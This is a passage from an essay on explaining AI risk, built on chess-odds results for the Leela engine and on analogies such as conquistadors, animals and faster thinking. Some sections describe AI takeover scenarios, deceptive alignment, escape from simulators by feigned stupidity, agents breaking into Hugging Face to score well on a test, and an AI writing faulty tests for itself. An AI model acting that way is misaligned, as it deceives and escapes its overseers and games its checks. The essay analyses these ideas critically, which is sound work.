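At queen odds, however, strong masters still hold their own. Nakamura drew a match at that handicap in bullet chess, in which each side has only a minute or so. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman, who at 78 runs the bots on home computers, says he usually loses at blitz but usually wins when there is more time. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, by December 2025 a person needed to be close to international master level to break even at queen odds in blitz. A player of titotal's strength, who beat Stockfish easily, would presumably lose nearly every such game.

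In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against a version of Leela that gives up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played with about three minutes per side. Kaufman then added a second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters still failed to come near an even score. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, lost more games than he won on his first day but won the match 20–14. Felix Xie, an international master, came closest of the others with 25–32.

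Another challenge, with Leela missing both knights, opened on 21 March. Kaufman rated this a slightly larger handicap. Kacper Drozdowski, another international master, had just beaten the engine convincingly at two-knight odds in practice games, after failing to do so at queen for knight. So simply counting the missing pieces does not give the right order of difficulty, which may depend partly on how well the volunteers have trained each version.

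### How an engine wins from a losing position

The odds engines win by making moves that a person is likely to answer badly, even if a perfect opponent would punish them. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random breaks even in the long run. Against someone who always throws rock, throwing paper every time does better, but it loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. The post argues that Leela takes the same kind of risk when it gives odds, playing in ways that an equally strong opponent could exploit.

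To do this, an engine needs a model of human error. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the volunteers, explains in the discussion with Kaufman that they have a network with a piece missing play against another network trained to play like a person. The two never swap colours, so the handicapped network learns good handicap play for one side and human play for the other. The volunteers used to train a network on about 100,000 such games and now use more than 400,000.

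The engine's search also has to account for the human's possible mistakes. Suppose a quiet move gives the engine a 20% chance of winning whatever the human does. A trap gives it a 70% chance if the human falls for it, but only 10% if the human sees through it. An engine that expects perfect replies values the trap at 10% and plays the quiet move. If the engine instead expects the human to fall for the trap 60% of the time, the trap is worth 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%, which makes it the better choice.

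An ordinary search tends to lose sight of such chances as it goes deeper. The more positions it examines, the more of its effort goes to the opponent's best reply, until the trap looks worthless. Joshi's method stops this shift. After a set number of looks at the opponent's replies, the program fixes the share of attention that each reply has received, and keeps to those shares however bad a reply later turns out to be. The engine can then think further ahead for its own side without assuming that the human does too. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

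| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, extra computing eventually made the engine worse at this task, because it was correctly solving a different problem. When the volunteers added Joshi's method to the bots, the bots' ratings against people online rose by about 150 points. Mcgowan says the method also led to some blunders, so a later version uses part of its computing to run a normal search as a check.

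The most visible result is that Leela avoids trades, which titotal's success against Stockfish was based on. Kaufman points out that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, although the difference is one point in both cases. Leela will therefore retreat a knight to a worse square to keep it on the board. It also steers towards unusual pawn arrangements, which people have little experience with, and often towards blocked positions where a player who is far ahead can't see how to make progress.

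None of this would work against someone who made no serious mistakes. In the discussion of *Queen for Knight challenge* (lkaufman, 2026), one participant argues that the engine cannot win, or even draw, unless the human blunders. That is right in principle, since the engine starts in a lost position, but Kaufman notes that a "blunder" need not be a single obvious error. At queen odds the human usually does make one, but at smaller handicaps people often lose their advantage through several small mistakes. In Jerusalem, everyone who won a game at rook odds scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with an engine's. Some people who scored 90–92% lost.

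### Why more time helps the human

A good player could avoid most of these mistakes by thinking for longer. Leela Chess Zero attributes the losses in Jerusalem to deep complications that master-level players can usually see through given enough time. A player with three minutes for a whole game has to trust first impressions, and the engine chooses moves to make those impressions unreliable.

The human also gets almost all the benefit of extra time, because Leela moves quickly at every time limit. In the queen-for-knight challenge, it took between one and two seconds a move, and people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it. One extra second per move therefore added over a minute to a winning player's original three.

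Liang's match shows the effect of thinking time within one player's results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives Liang's score as one win, seven draws and six losses. Ten of the games were at three minutes plus two seconds a move, and Liang drew four and lost six. Liang won one of the four slower games and drew the other three. Benjamin was 60 and rated much lower than Nakamura, but he won a classical match with the same handicap that Nakamura had when he later lost 14–2 at blitz. The engine had improved in between, so time explains only part of that difference.

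Leela Chess Zero estimates a gap of about 600 rating points between blitz and classical play at rook odds. It estimates that in classical chess a person would break even at a rating of about 2400 with rook odds and 2600 with knight odds, both well within the range of living players.

In the thread with lkaufman, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that blitz proves nothing because it is far too easy to make silly errors, and asks for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replies that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in them, but he accepts that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. Whittington's criticism is a good reason not to quote the blitz results alone, but it does not refute the Jerusalem result, where the players had 90 minutes and the engine still won more than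 three times as many games as it lost.

### How far to trust the scores

By December 2025 the bots had played more than a million games on Lichess, but *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs many of them, suggests several reasons why the results overstate the engine's strength. People choose their own handicap, and those who start to win regularly tend to stop or move on to a harder one, while those who keep losing often keep playing. Many also copy Leela's speed and so play worse than they would against a person. A reader adds that the games are unrated, so people may resign early and ask for another. One user played more than a thousand games at a single handicap, which visibly distorted a graph.

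The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems. It offered prize money for wins and draws, the organisers knew who was playing, and most players thought on real boards before entering their moves. But with only 31 games, luck alone could easily have moved the engine's performance rating by 100 points in either direction. The field was also young, and young players are often stronger than their ratings, so the result may understate how well Leela played. Kaufman, the source of many of the reported results, also helps develop the bots, though anyone can replay the Jerusalem games on Lichess.

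### What a speaker can claim

The handicap games support the claim that a gap in skill can outweigh a large deficit in material. An extra rook is a huge advantage between equals, but it is not enough for most strong tournament players to beat Leela, even with plenty of time. This example is useful for a listener who assumes that whoever starts with more must win. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that a friend of the author understood AI risk better after a conversation about Leela.

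Handicap games also show that the size of a safe advantage can change quickly. In March 2024 an extra knight was enough for Navara to win comfortably in fast games. By the middle of 2025 it was far from enough for Nakamura, a stronger player, because the engine, Leela, had better training, a better search and somewhat faster hardware. Leela learned from a model of human players in general, so it could in principle improve further by adapting to the habits of one opponent. Any measurement of how much advantage people need against today's system will probably go out of date.

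titotal's general conclusion has survived all this, even though the figures for Stockfish have not. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 normal games of chess in their life lost repeatedly at queen odds. Against Leela without its bishops and knights, the same person managed to win within about ten games. With only a queen and two rooks to worry about, and fewer after some trades, it became possible to check every threat. A large enough advantage can therefore make up for a great deal of ignorance, and simplifying the position makes the advantage count for more.

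An accurate short explanation would be, "A chess engine trained to play without a rook can still beat strong tournament players more often than it loses to them. Those players can compete with it if it starts without its queen, especially if they have time to think. So a head start helps, but you can't assume yours is big enough."

Handicap games show that a chess engine can overcome some disadvantages, but not that it can overcome any disadvantage. It is therefore an overstatement to say, "Computers now beat grandmasters even without a queen, so it doesn't matter that we start with all the resources." That claim also leaves out the time limit and the players who win or draw. A sceptic makes a similar mistake by arguing that people have nothing to fear because an amateur with an extra queen can beat the best chess computer. This argument also relies on an engine that nobody had trained for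 handicap games.

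## Where a board game differs from the world

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Listeners often sense that games differ from the real world before they can say how. The two differ in several ways, and not all of the differences are reassuring.

| In chess | In a conflict between people and an AI | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
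| The rules fix every legal move | Both sides can do things nobody has thought of | Mostly the AI, if it is better at finding new options |
| Both players see the whole board | Both sides have secrets | Whoever can find out more about the other |
| The opponent sits down at the board | People may not know they have an opponent | The AI |
| The sides start with equal forces | The AI starts out on hardware and electricity that people control | People, at first |
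| A player can work out a plan by thinking | Many plans need experiments | People, because experiments take time and can attract attention |
| One player faces one opponent | Billions of people and many AI systems act at once | People, if the other AI systems are on their side |
| Everyone knows that each player wants to win | Someone has to argue for what the AI wants | Neither side |

### Open rules, secrets and surprise

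A chess player has perhaps thirty legal moves, and none of them involves hiring someone or breaking into a computer. Less restrictive rules leave a cleverer player more strategies to find. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* treats it as reassuring that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. A reader replies that the lesson changes as games get richer, from noughts and crosses through chess to Go, and the world is much richer than Go.

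Chess players must stay within the rules of the game, but people dealing with a superintelligent system could also pass laws, cut off its power or decide not to build it at all. A speaker should mention these options, because a listener who has thought of them will otherwise feel that the chess example was chosen to hide them.

Poker is a better comparison than chess for a conflict with secrets. According to *Playing in the dark* (2026), an essay about how hard it is to steer the arrival of powerful AI, a strong professional's edge over a merely competent player is about 5% of the money wagered. Over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands, luck matters more than skill. A speaker should concede that hidden information makes the better player's victory less certain than it is in chess. But poker players can't look at each other's cards, whereas an AI might read people's emails and people might read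 the AI's working notes, so secrecy helps whichever side is better at finding out what the other is hiding.

An AI could surprise its opponents by hiding that there is a contest at all. An amateur facing a grandmaster knows they are playing a game, but a misaligned system might behave well until it could win, which researchers call deceptive alignment. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They expect a system to prove itself in less important work long before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, objects that people already give systems such access, and cites the use of AI by the United States armed forces.

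Good behaviour in minor work is reassuring if a system is merely unreliable, but much less so if it can tell when the stakes are low. This difference is worth raising when a listener says "we would see it coming", provided the speaker presents concealment as a possibility and doesn't assume it.

### Intelligence is not the same as power

An AI system begins in a data centre that people own and supply with electricity. This gives people a head start, and in handicap chess, a player with a large enough head start can beat a far more skilled opponent.

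Toby Walsh cites permits, courts and protesters to argue that the paper clip story confuses intelligence with power. He suggests in CNA that data centres are the nearest thing we have to the paper clip factories, and observes that people are increasingly resisting them.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general version of this argument, saying that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people have it because of their tools and institutions. Their update, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Many of the limits on a system therefore lie outside it, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. They apply this even to AI that builds better AI, though they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI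 achieves such self-improvement.

Other writers also doubt that change would be sudden. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that speculative books treat advanced AI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions. Axios's *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even if AI improved explosively in the laboratories, daily life could take far longer to change, because companies have to reorganise their work and workers have to decide when to trust the systems.

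These are good reasons to expect slow economic change, but weaker reasons to expect protection from a hostile system, because much of this friction only affects someone who asks permission or acts openly. Protesters can block a data centre because they know where it is. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does little to restrain a system that causes harm from inside the company that built it.

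*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that intelligence isn't enough for power, but argues that it is necessary, and that powerful people who lack it hire people who have it ("they hire all the physicists"). An AI could hire people too. The best response to Walsh is to agree that intelligence and power are different, then explain how a system might use its intelligence to gain power, rather than repeat how intelligent it would be.

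### Plans that need experiments

The newsletter Second Thoughts argues that computers do well at chess partly because the game is orderly enough for trillions of exact calculations to be useful. AlphaZero needed less than 24 hours of training, spread over many processors, to play better than any human. It could do this because a computer can simulate chess exactly, whereas it can only approximate a power station.

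A program learning chess can also go back to an earlier position and try a different move, but nobody can reset the world, as the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They explain why long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error when the reward comes only at the end. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk at each step, for example, a learner would get through 100 steps only about once in 170 attempts. An AI planning to take over would presumably have no earlier attempts to learn from.

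The need for experiments would slow a superintelligence in science as well. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers an AI asked to design a fusion power plant. The AI would start with imperfect simulations rather than produce a perfect design after a moment's thought. It would then choose experiments, perhaps more efficiently than people do, to find out what the simulations had missed.

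Yudkowsky (2025), in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, replies that people exaggerate how much the need for experiments slows progress. The story is about Mr. Humman, a mediocre club player who believes that nobody can be truly better at chess than he is. When he claims that a machine would need exactly as many experiments as people do, a young woman called Tessa tells him that inventions have often arrived about a decade after they became possible, because nobody had thought of them, and that modern AI methods would have done useful things on the computers of 2001. She also mentions AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes that used to take laborious X-ray work to determine, and an AI model that designed new bacteria-infecting viruses, some of which worked the first time.

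These examples show that skill can replace many experiments. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and somebody still had to make the viruses to find out which worked. Experiments can be cheap, though. Walsh reports that researchers at Stanford made 16 new viruses in this way for at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars.

It is safer to tell a listener that a better planner needs fewer tests than to claim, mistakenly, that a superintelligence would work everything out in advance. AI's successes in mathematics don't show that it could. Walsh notes that AI has solved one of the seven most famous open problems in mathematics, but a mathematician, like a chess player, can reach the answer by thinking alone.

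### One opponent against many

In chess, a team gets one move per turn no matter how many players it has. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, choosing one move a day together, won one. Outside chess, a million people can do a million things at once, so a larger group has more of an advantage. An AI that could run many copies of itself would eventually gain this advantage too.

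Barak and Edelman think the usual picture leaves out the most important help people would have, which is other AI systems. They accept that AI will become far better than people at many things, but they distinguish systems with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from systems that plan their own strategy over years. In their view, the relevant contest is between a long-term system and people aided by powerful short-term systems. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers. They doubt that the all-AI firm would have an overwhelming advantage, because the engineers would do most of the useful work.

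The history of chess is less encouraging about the human chief executive. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and an engine play as a team. For years such teams beat engines playing alone, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* dates the end of that advantage to about 2013, when the human partner became useless. In Yudkowsky's story, Mr. Humman loses to a visiting master, Mr. Assi, and then offers to team up with him so that each can cover the other's weaknesses. Tessa explains that Mr. Assi would gain nothing, because he would need longer to explain a chess problem to Mr. Humman than to solve it himself, and he would then have to check Mr. Humman's answer.

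A person who plays the moves of a top engine will do as well as the engine. Centaur chess therefore suggests that people's strategic advice may become worthless, not that a side with people on it must lose. People's chances against a hostile AI depend heavily on whether they have trustworthy AI systems that are nearly as capable. It is better to raise this point before the listener does. Stories with a single AI are easy to follow, but they leave out what may be people's best defence.

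### Why skill may count for less in long plans

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that foresight has limits. Far enough ahead, even the best weather model does no better than the average for the time of year, and they expect the same of forecasts about companies and countries, where huge numbers of people react to one another. Beyond a certain point, extra intelligence doesn't improve predictions, and a scheme that depends on a long tree of moves and countermoves (what they call "three-dimensional chess") will fail however clever the schemer is.

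Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors averaged about 1.2 but earned a third as much as the executives. If running large organisations depended mainly on raw mental ability, Barak and Edelman argue, their leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

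The Swedish figures do not prove very much. Among the chief executives, average scores rose with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7 on the army's scale, as one would expect if ability helped. But companies also choose leaders for their connections and confidence. And a comparison between people can't show what would happen with a system that thinks much faster than any of them and can work on thousands of problems at once.

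*Playing in the dark* gives the example of the Whiz Kids, the brilliant young analysts Robert McNamara brought in when President Kennedy made him secretary of defense. They reasoned carefully about the Vietnam War and managed what they could count, such as casualties and air missions. Those figures improved while the United States lost the war. The essay argues that political conflicts often have no solution for a clever person to find. For example, the Vatican and the Chinese Communist Party both claim the right to appoint Catholic bishops in China, and it is hard to see how a superintelligence could design a mechanism to settle that dispute.

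The Vietnam example is a fair warning against treating politics as a puzzle. But the Whiz Kids were trying to secure a government that people would accept, which is harder than causing destruction. A system indifferent to people would not need to settle political disputes such as who appoints the bishops. The example is therefore a stronger objection to stories in which an AI smoothly steers a whole society for decades than to stories in which it only has to disable its opponents.

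Narayanan and Kapoor have put the argument in a testable form. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, distinguishes tasks where people lack computing speed from those where they lack knowledge or where the task itself sets the limit, and concludes that most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor believe that trained forecasters are already close to the best anyone could do, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters at predicting geopolitical events such as elections.

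*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that events are already proving Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction wrong. It cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute showing that language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind the most accurate human forecasters, or roughly a year of progress. The institute projected at the time that AI would match those forecasters by the middle of 2027. A tie would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, though, because they would expect one if people are already near the limit. Their prediction would fail only if AI moved clearly ahead of trained forecasters.

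The two also predicted that AI would not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than a human in one-to-one debates. People can change their opinion in a debate without acting against their own interests, so the experiment does not test the prediction. The paper also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are more relevant, but they can't show whether an AI could persuade a particular person, such as a guard, when it needed to.

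### How small advantages add up

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI would need only one strategy that people couldn't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. That asks too much, since nobody can rule out every possible plan. A better reply to the essay is that a capable agent doesn't need a long, intricate plan. It could gather money, keep its options open and respond to events faster than its opponents. Chaos would make everyone's forecasts unreliable, so adjusting quickly would matter more.

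In Yudkowsky's story, Mr. Humman insists that a single number can't capture a chess player's ability, because different players are better at different tactics. Tessa agrees that the details are complicated, but asks him to imagine a small arrow for every possible position, pointing to whichever of two players would probably choose the better move. If 90% of the arrows point to one player, that player will nearly always win.

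Even a much smaller advantage adds up over many contests. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each of many separate contests. It will win a majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. This partly answers the point in *Playing in the dark* that history happens only once, because even if humanity meets superintelligence only once, that meeting could involve thousands of decisions.

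The calculation assumes that losing one contest does not affect the next. If people would shut the system down the first time they caught it doing something wrong, a 55% chance of success at each step would be far too low, and so would many higher chances. The speaker and the listener may disagree about this assumption, in which case it helps to ask whether the AI could make mistakes and still succeed.

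Skill is also harder to rank outside games. *Superhuman isn't well specified* observes that "better at persuasion" could mean changing a view a little or a lot, and that it matters how firmly the person held it. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* points out that even in chess, the best move depends on the opponent, and elite players will accept a slightly worse position to reach one their opponent has not prepared for. apriiori still thinks a superintelligence could easily defeat humanity. A reader of Yudkowsky's story cites DeepMind research in which many games combine an overall ranking by skill with rock-paper-scissors relationships between players at the same level. In these games, a beginner will rarely beat a master, though differences in style can decide a game between equals.

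Chess is narrower than the world, as Mr. Assi himself points out in Yudkowsky's story. He tells Mr. Humman that there must be many things Mr. Humman could teach him, but not about chess, because the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth". One player can be better than another at everything that matters in a game, but in the world even a far superior mind may lack some local fact that a mediocre person knows. Yudkowsky clearly believes that a superintelligence would win anyway, but his story illustrates that belief without proving it.

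### Chess assumes that there is a contest

Chess players have agreed to try to beat each other. The game is no evidence that an AI would try to beat anyone, so that claim needs a separate argument.

Barak and Edelman say such an argument would have to establish that some powerful AI has long-term goals, and that in several important fields only systems with long-term goals are powerful. Otherwise, people could rely on systems with short-term goals. They doubt the second claim in particular, arguing that a long-term goal will reliably emerge from short-term training only if it has some connection with what the training rewards. For example, an AI programmer might be trained with a reward for each piece of software that passes its tests. In use, it might also write the tests for its own later work. But its training rewarded each task separately, so nothing taught it to write a faulty test and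 accept a low score now in order to collect easy rewards later.

The reasoning is sound within its limits, but part of it is out of date. In 2022, training by reward had worked mainly in games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train general-purpose agents on long tasks, which gives long-term goals more opportunity to develop. A short-term goal can also be enough to cause trouble, as it was for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, whose goal was only to do well on a test. This is still far from evidence that an AI would aim to take over the world.

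Chess is still useful for reminding people what it feels like to be helpless against a much better player. A reader of Yudkowsky's story describes using it only for this in a seven-minute talk on AI risk to a local public speaking club. The talk relied mostly on examples of AI systems already acting against their users' wishes. The audience was sceptical at first and seemed more open by the end.

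A speaker who uses chess this way can say, "Chess shows why you might lose to something much smarter without knowing how, but not that the smarter system would want to fight you."

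## Choosing among other comparisons

Many listeners have never played serious chess, so a speaker can offer them other comparisons. Before using one, it helps to work out which claim it supports, what it assumes and how the listener is likely to reply.

| Comparison | Claim it supports | What it takes for granted | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of the past facing modern technology | Any list of methods we draw up will be incomplete | Important discoveries remain, and an AI could make and use them | "We know far more science than they did" |
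| Conquest by small forces | A newcomer can take power without being stronger than everyone else combined | An AI could find allies | "Disease and local armies did most of it" |
| Humans and other animals | The more capable side can do harm without hatred | An AI would care as little about us as we do about most animals | "No animal designed us" |
| Differences of speed | People might not react in time | Faster thinking leads to faster results | "It still has to wait for the physical world" |
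| AI's own record | Machines already use methods that people did not expect | Stronger systems will do so where it matters | "Nobody got hurt" |

### A visitor from the past

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest imagining a trip back to 1925 to describe modern life. They note that most people then had never driven a car, listened to the radio or seen a refrigerator. To explain social media or obesity, the visitor would have to describe many connected inventions and change how the listener saw the world. A true account would therefore sound less believable than a made-up one with fewer surprises. Yudkowsky and Soares call their own story of an AI takeover "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

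This comparison is a good answer to someone who rejects the subject because it sounds like science fiction. It shows that strangeness is a poor reason to dismiss a forecast, though it is no reason to believe one either. Someone in 1925 who heard predictions of pocket telephones and a flying car for every family had no good way to tell which would come true.

Arbital's air conditioner example makes a stronger claim, because its medieval engineer doesn't know a law of nature, whereas the person in 1925 mostly lacks news of later inventions. Asked how people of the future might cool a house, the engineer could give sensible answers, such as building it somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. But an air conditioner depends on the relation between pressure and temperature, which nobody knew about then, so even an exact drawing would give the engineer no reason to expect cold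 air to come out.

Yudkowsky calls a strategy like this "magic", meaning that you would not understand it even while watching it work. A listener may object that modern physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary objects, so there can't be many more surprises like the air conditioner. That objection is reasonable if the speaker has new physics in mind, but *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) uses the human mind as its example, which people understand badly and which is subject to optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis. A speaker who uses the air conditioner comparison should say where the unknown laws might be, and psychology and biology are better candidates than mechanics.

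Both versions leave out how long the inventions took. They show that unrecognisable methods exist, but not how quickly an AI could find one.

### A few hundred soldiers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s to answer the common objection that an AI couldn't take over because it has no army. His 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, argues against a simple model in which an AI starts in a laboratory with very little and so needs godlike powers to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

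Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean had no such powers. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many of the Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo thinks they won by persuading people to obey them. Each victory brought new allies for the next battle, so they never had to defeat everyone at once. By the same reasoning, an AI might begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up in charge of it.

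Historians dispute the popular story that a handful of Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. According to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), Spaniards made up less than 1% of the force that besieged the Aztec capital. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many were subjects of the empire. Restall (2023), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, writes that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role.

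The Spaniards also relied on local advice. The archaeologist David Carballo says in Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* that Cortés "was being coached all the time by Native peoples". The Tlaxcalans, who became his best-known allies, fought him for about 20 days before agreeing to a truce.

Disease also contributed to the Aztecs' defeat. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, the Aztecs caught the Spaniards fleeing the city on the night of 30 June 1520 and killed half of them. Smallpox struck the capital while Cortés was regrouping in Tlaxcala. The outbreak lasted 70 days and killed tens of thousands of people, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac, according to HistoryNet.

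Kokotajlo has replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even if it had killed 90% of the Aztecs and Incas, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. One critic answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than nine-tenths. The critic added that Afonso mostly took trading ports. Kokotajlo at first accepted the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos and disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

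The point about allies weakens his argument less than it might seem to, because his model is about gaining allies and he says himself that 98% of Cortés's army was native. But it does change what the example shows. The Tlaxcalans were using the Spaniards against an old enemy, and nobody controlled Mexico when the city fell. Oxford University Press puts the end of the invasion wars 26 years later. The closest parallel is an AI that gains power because human rivals want its help against each other. That scenario is worth warning people about, though it is slower and less dramatic than the one most speakers have in mind.

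The examples are also mostly of conquests that succeeded, so they can't tell us how often a small force wins, only that it sometimes does. When someone asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same.

At least one commander relied on the popular version in battle. In Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*, the historian Diego Javier Luis describes how Luis Pérez Dasmariñas faced a Chinese uprising in Spanish-held Manila in 1603. He led his men against a larger force on unfamiliar ground, assuring them that "25 soldiers are enough for all of China". His opponents broke his legs and beat him senseless, and the attack led to his death.

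A speaker who still wants this comparison should put the allies in the first sentence: "Cortés won because huge numbers of local people fought beside him for their own reasons, and an AI might find allies in the same way." The heroic version is inaccurate and comes from veterans who were promoting themselves and had reasons to belittle the people they fought. A listener who knows this may well stop trusting the speaker.

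### Gorillas, ants and cats

People have destroyed the homes of many animals they didn't hate, because they wanted the land for something else. This comparison takes about ten seconds to make and is the quickest way to explain that an AI need not be malicious to be dangerous.

In a longer version, from the discussion of *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, apes debate whether to create humans. Some worry that humans will get the bananas at the very top of the tree, or lure leopards to the colony and then hide. Others are reassured that humans, being descended from apes, will share ape values. None mentions farming, guns or zoos, because no ape could conceive of them. The person who described this debate thinks people are in the same position when they list the ways an AI might defeat them.

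The comparison is weak because it infers an AI's motives from human ones. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who wrote the post under discussion, says that the argument from gorillas and ants "smuggles in" assumptions about how an AI's mind would work. People clear forests because they evolved to want food, comfort and status, whereas an AI did not evolve, and its developers train it on human writing and try to make it helpful. Developers also test an AI before releasing it, while apes had no role in training or testing humans. A listener who points this out is raising the same disagreement about training that Yudkowsky and Soares have with Barnett and colleagues, and comparing AI to another animal won't settle it.

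One reader of Critch's post found it odd that a superintelligence would be interested in people's atoms rather than in the fact that only people have ever created a superintelligence. The reader then offered a more charitable interpretation, that such a system might barely distinguish a person from the concrete wall behind them. Such indifference is possible, but the comparison assumes it without evidence.

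People's treatment of animals is also mixed. Some people spend their lives protecting gorillas, and a pet cat does very well with an owner whose methods it can't understand. So the comparison supports only the conclusion that the weaker party's fate depends largely on what the stronger one wants. Most listeners will accept that, and it leads to the question of what an AI would want.

### Thinking faster

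Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) puts the reader in the AI's place. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, and people work out that the changes encode a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third. Physicists use the pictures to deduce the laws of another universe, whose inhabitants are running ours as a simulation. These aliens are slow and not very bright. Humanity pretends to be stupid, persuades them to grant access to their internet, and gets one of them to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The escape takes three of the aliens' days, or half a billion years on Earth.

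The story makes superhuman ability easy to imagine, because its characters do only what clever people with plenty of time could do. Readers also accept the motive without argument, because they are human and take humanity's side, so they don't ask why it would want to get out. A commenter under *That Alien Message The Animation* agrees that it is "a poor analogy for AI risk" but thinks it is a fairly reasonable way to see why a vastly superhuman AI would be a problem if it were misaligned and nothing else held it back.

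Half a billion years in three days is a speed-up of about 60 billion times. Critch uses a smaller figure of 10 million, apparently from dividing a computer chip's billion cycles per second by the hundred or so times per second that a brain cell can fire. At that rate, one second would feel to the AI like nearly four months. Several readers called this implausible because a large AI model needs a huge number of chip cycles for each step of its thinking, and running everything at full speed would produce too much heat. One of them thought a factor of 100 was entirely plausible and that the argument still mostly worked.

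Critch shows a slow-motion film of people on a railway platform, who look almost like statues. A reader worked out from the camera's frame rate that the film slows them down only about 26 times, so a speaker can make the point without mentioning speedups in the millions. An AI that thought 100 times faster than people would have a century of thinking time for each of our years.

Critch turned to the film after about 12 years of conversations in which people found ways to block each story of harm, one at a time. Critch tried the speed argument on around 30 people and showed about half of them the film. Those who saw it seemed to spend considerably longer thinking of ways things could go wrong. This is one person's impression from a small number of conversations, and it concerns how much people thought, not whether their conclusions were accurate.

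The best objection is that thinking 100 times faster does not mean acting 100 times faster. A moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a drone flying 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. People also need time to read, decide and travel, which slows any plan that depends on them.

A defender of the comparison replied by describing a war in which one side gets only four days a year. The other side would have a huge advantage even without secret weapons or any knowledge of its enemy's plans. Another defender pointed out that a fast AI could telephone thousands of people at once, give each its full attention, and hang up on anyone it failed to persuade. Both replies are sound, but only up to a point. Speed helps a great deal with reading, writing, programming and talking, but much less with growing cells or building a factory.

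*That Alien Message* also makes the bolder claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. The argument is that, mathematically, one bit of information can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. In principle, 20 bits could therefore pick out one possibility in a million, though scientists learn far less than this from the same amount of data.

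But a high limit doesn't show that any real machine could approach it, and the method the story uses to illustrate the limit needs infinite computing power. Einstein's own case is also discouraging, since he spent more than a year on a wrong track and left it partly because his calculations did not match the observed motion of Mercury. A speaker should use the part about speed without the part about the apple.

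### What AI has already done

All of these comparisons rely on the listener's imagination. Real AI systems have also surprised people, and a sceptic can look up those cases.

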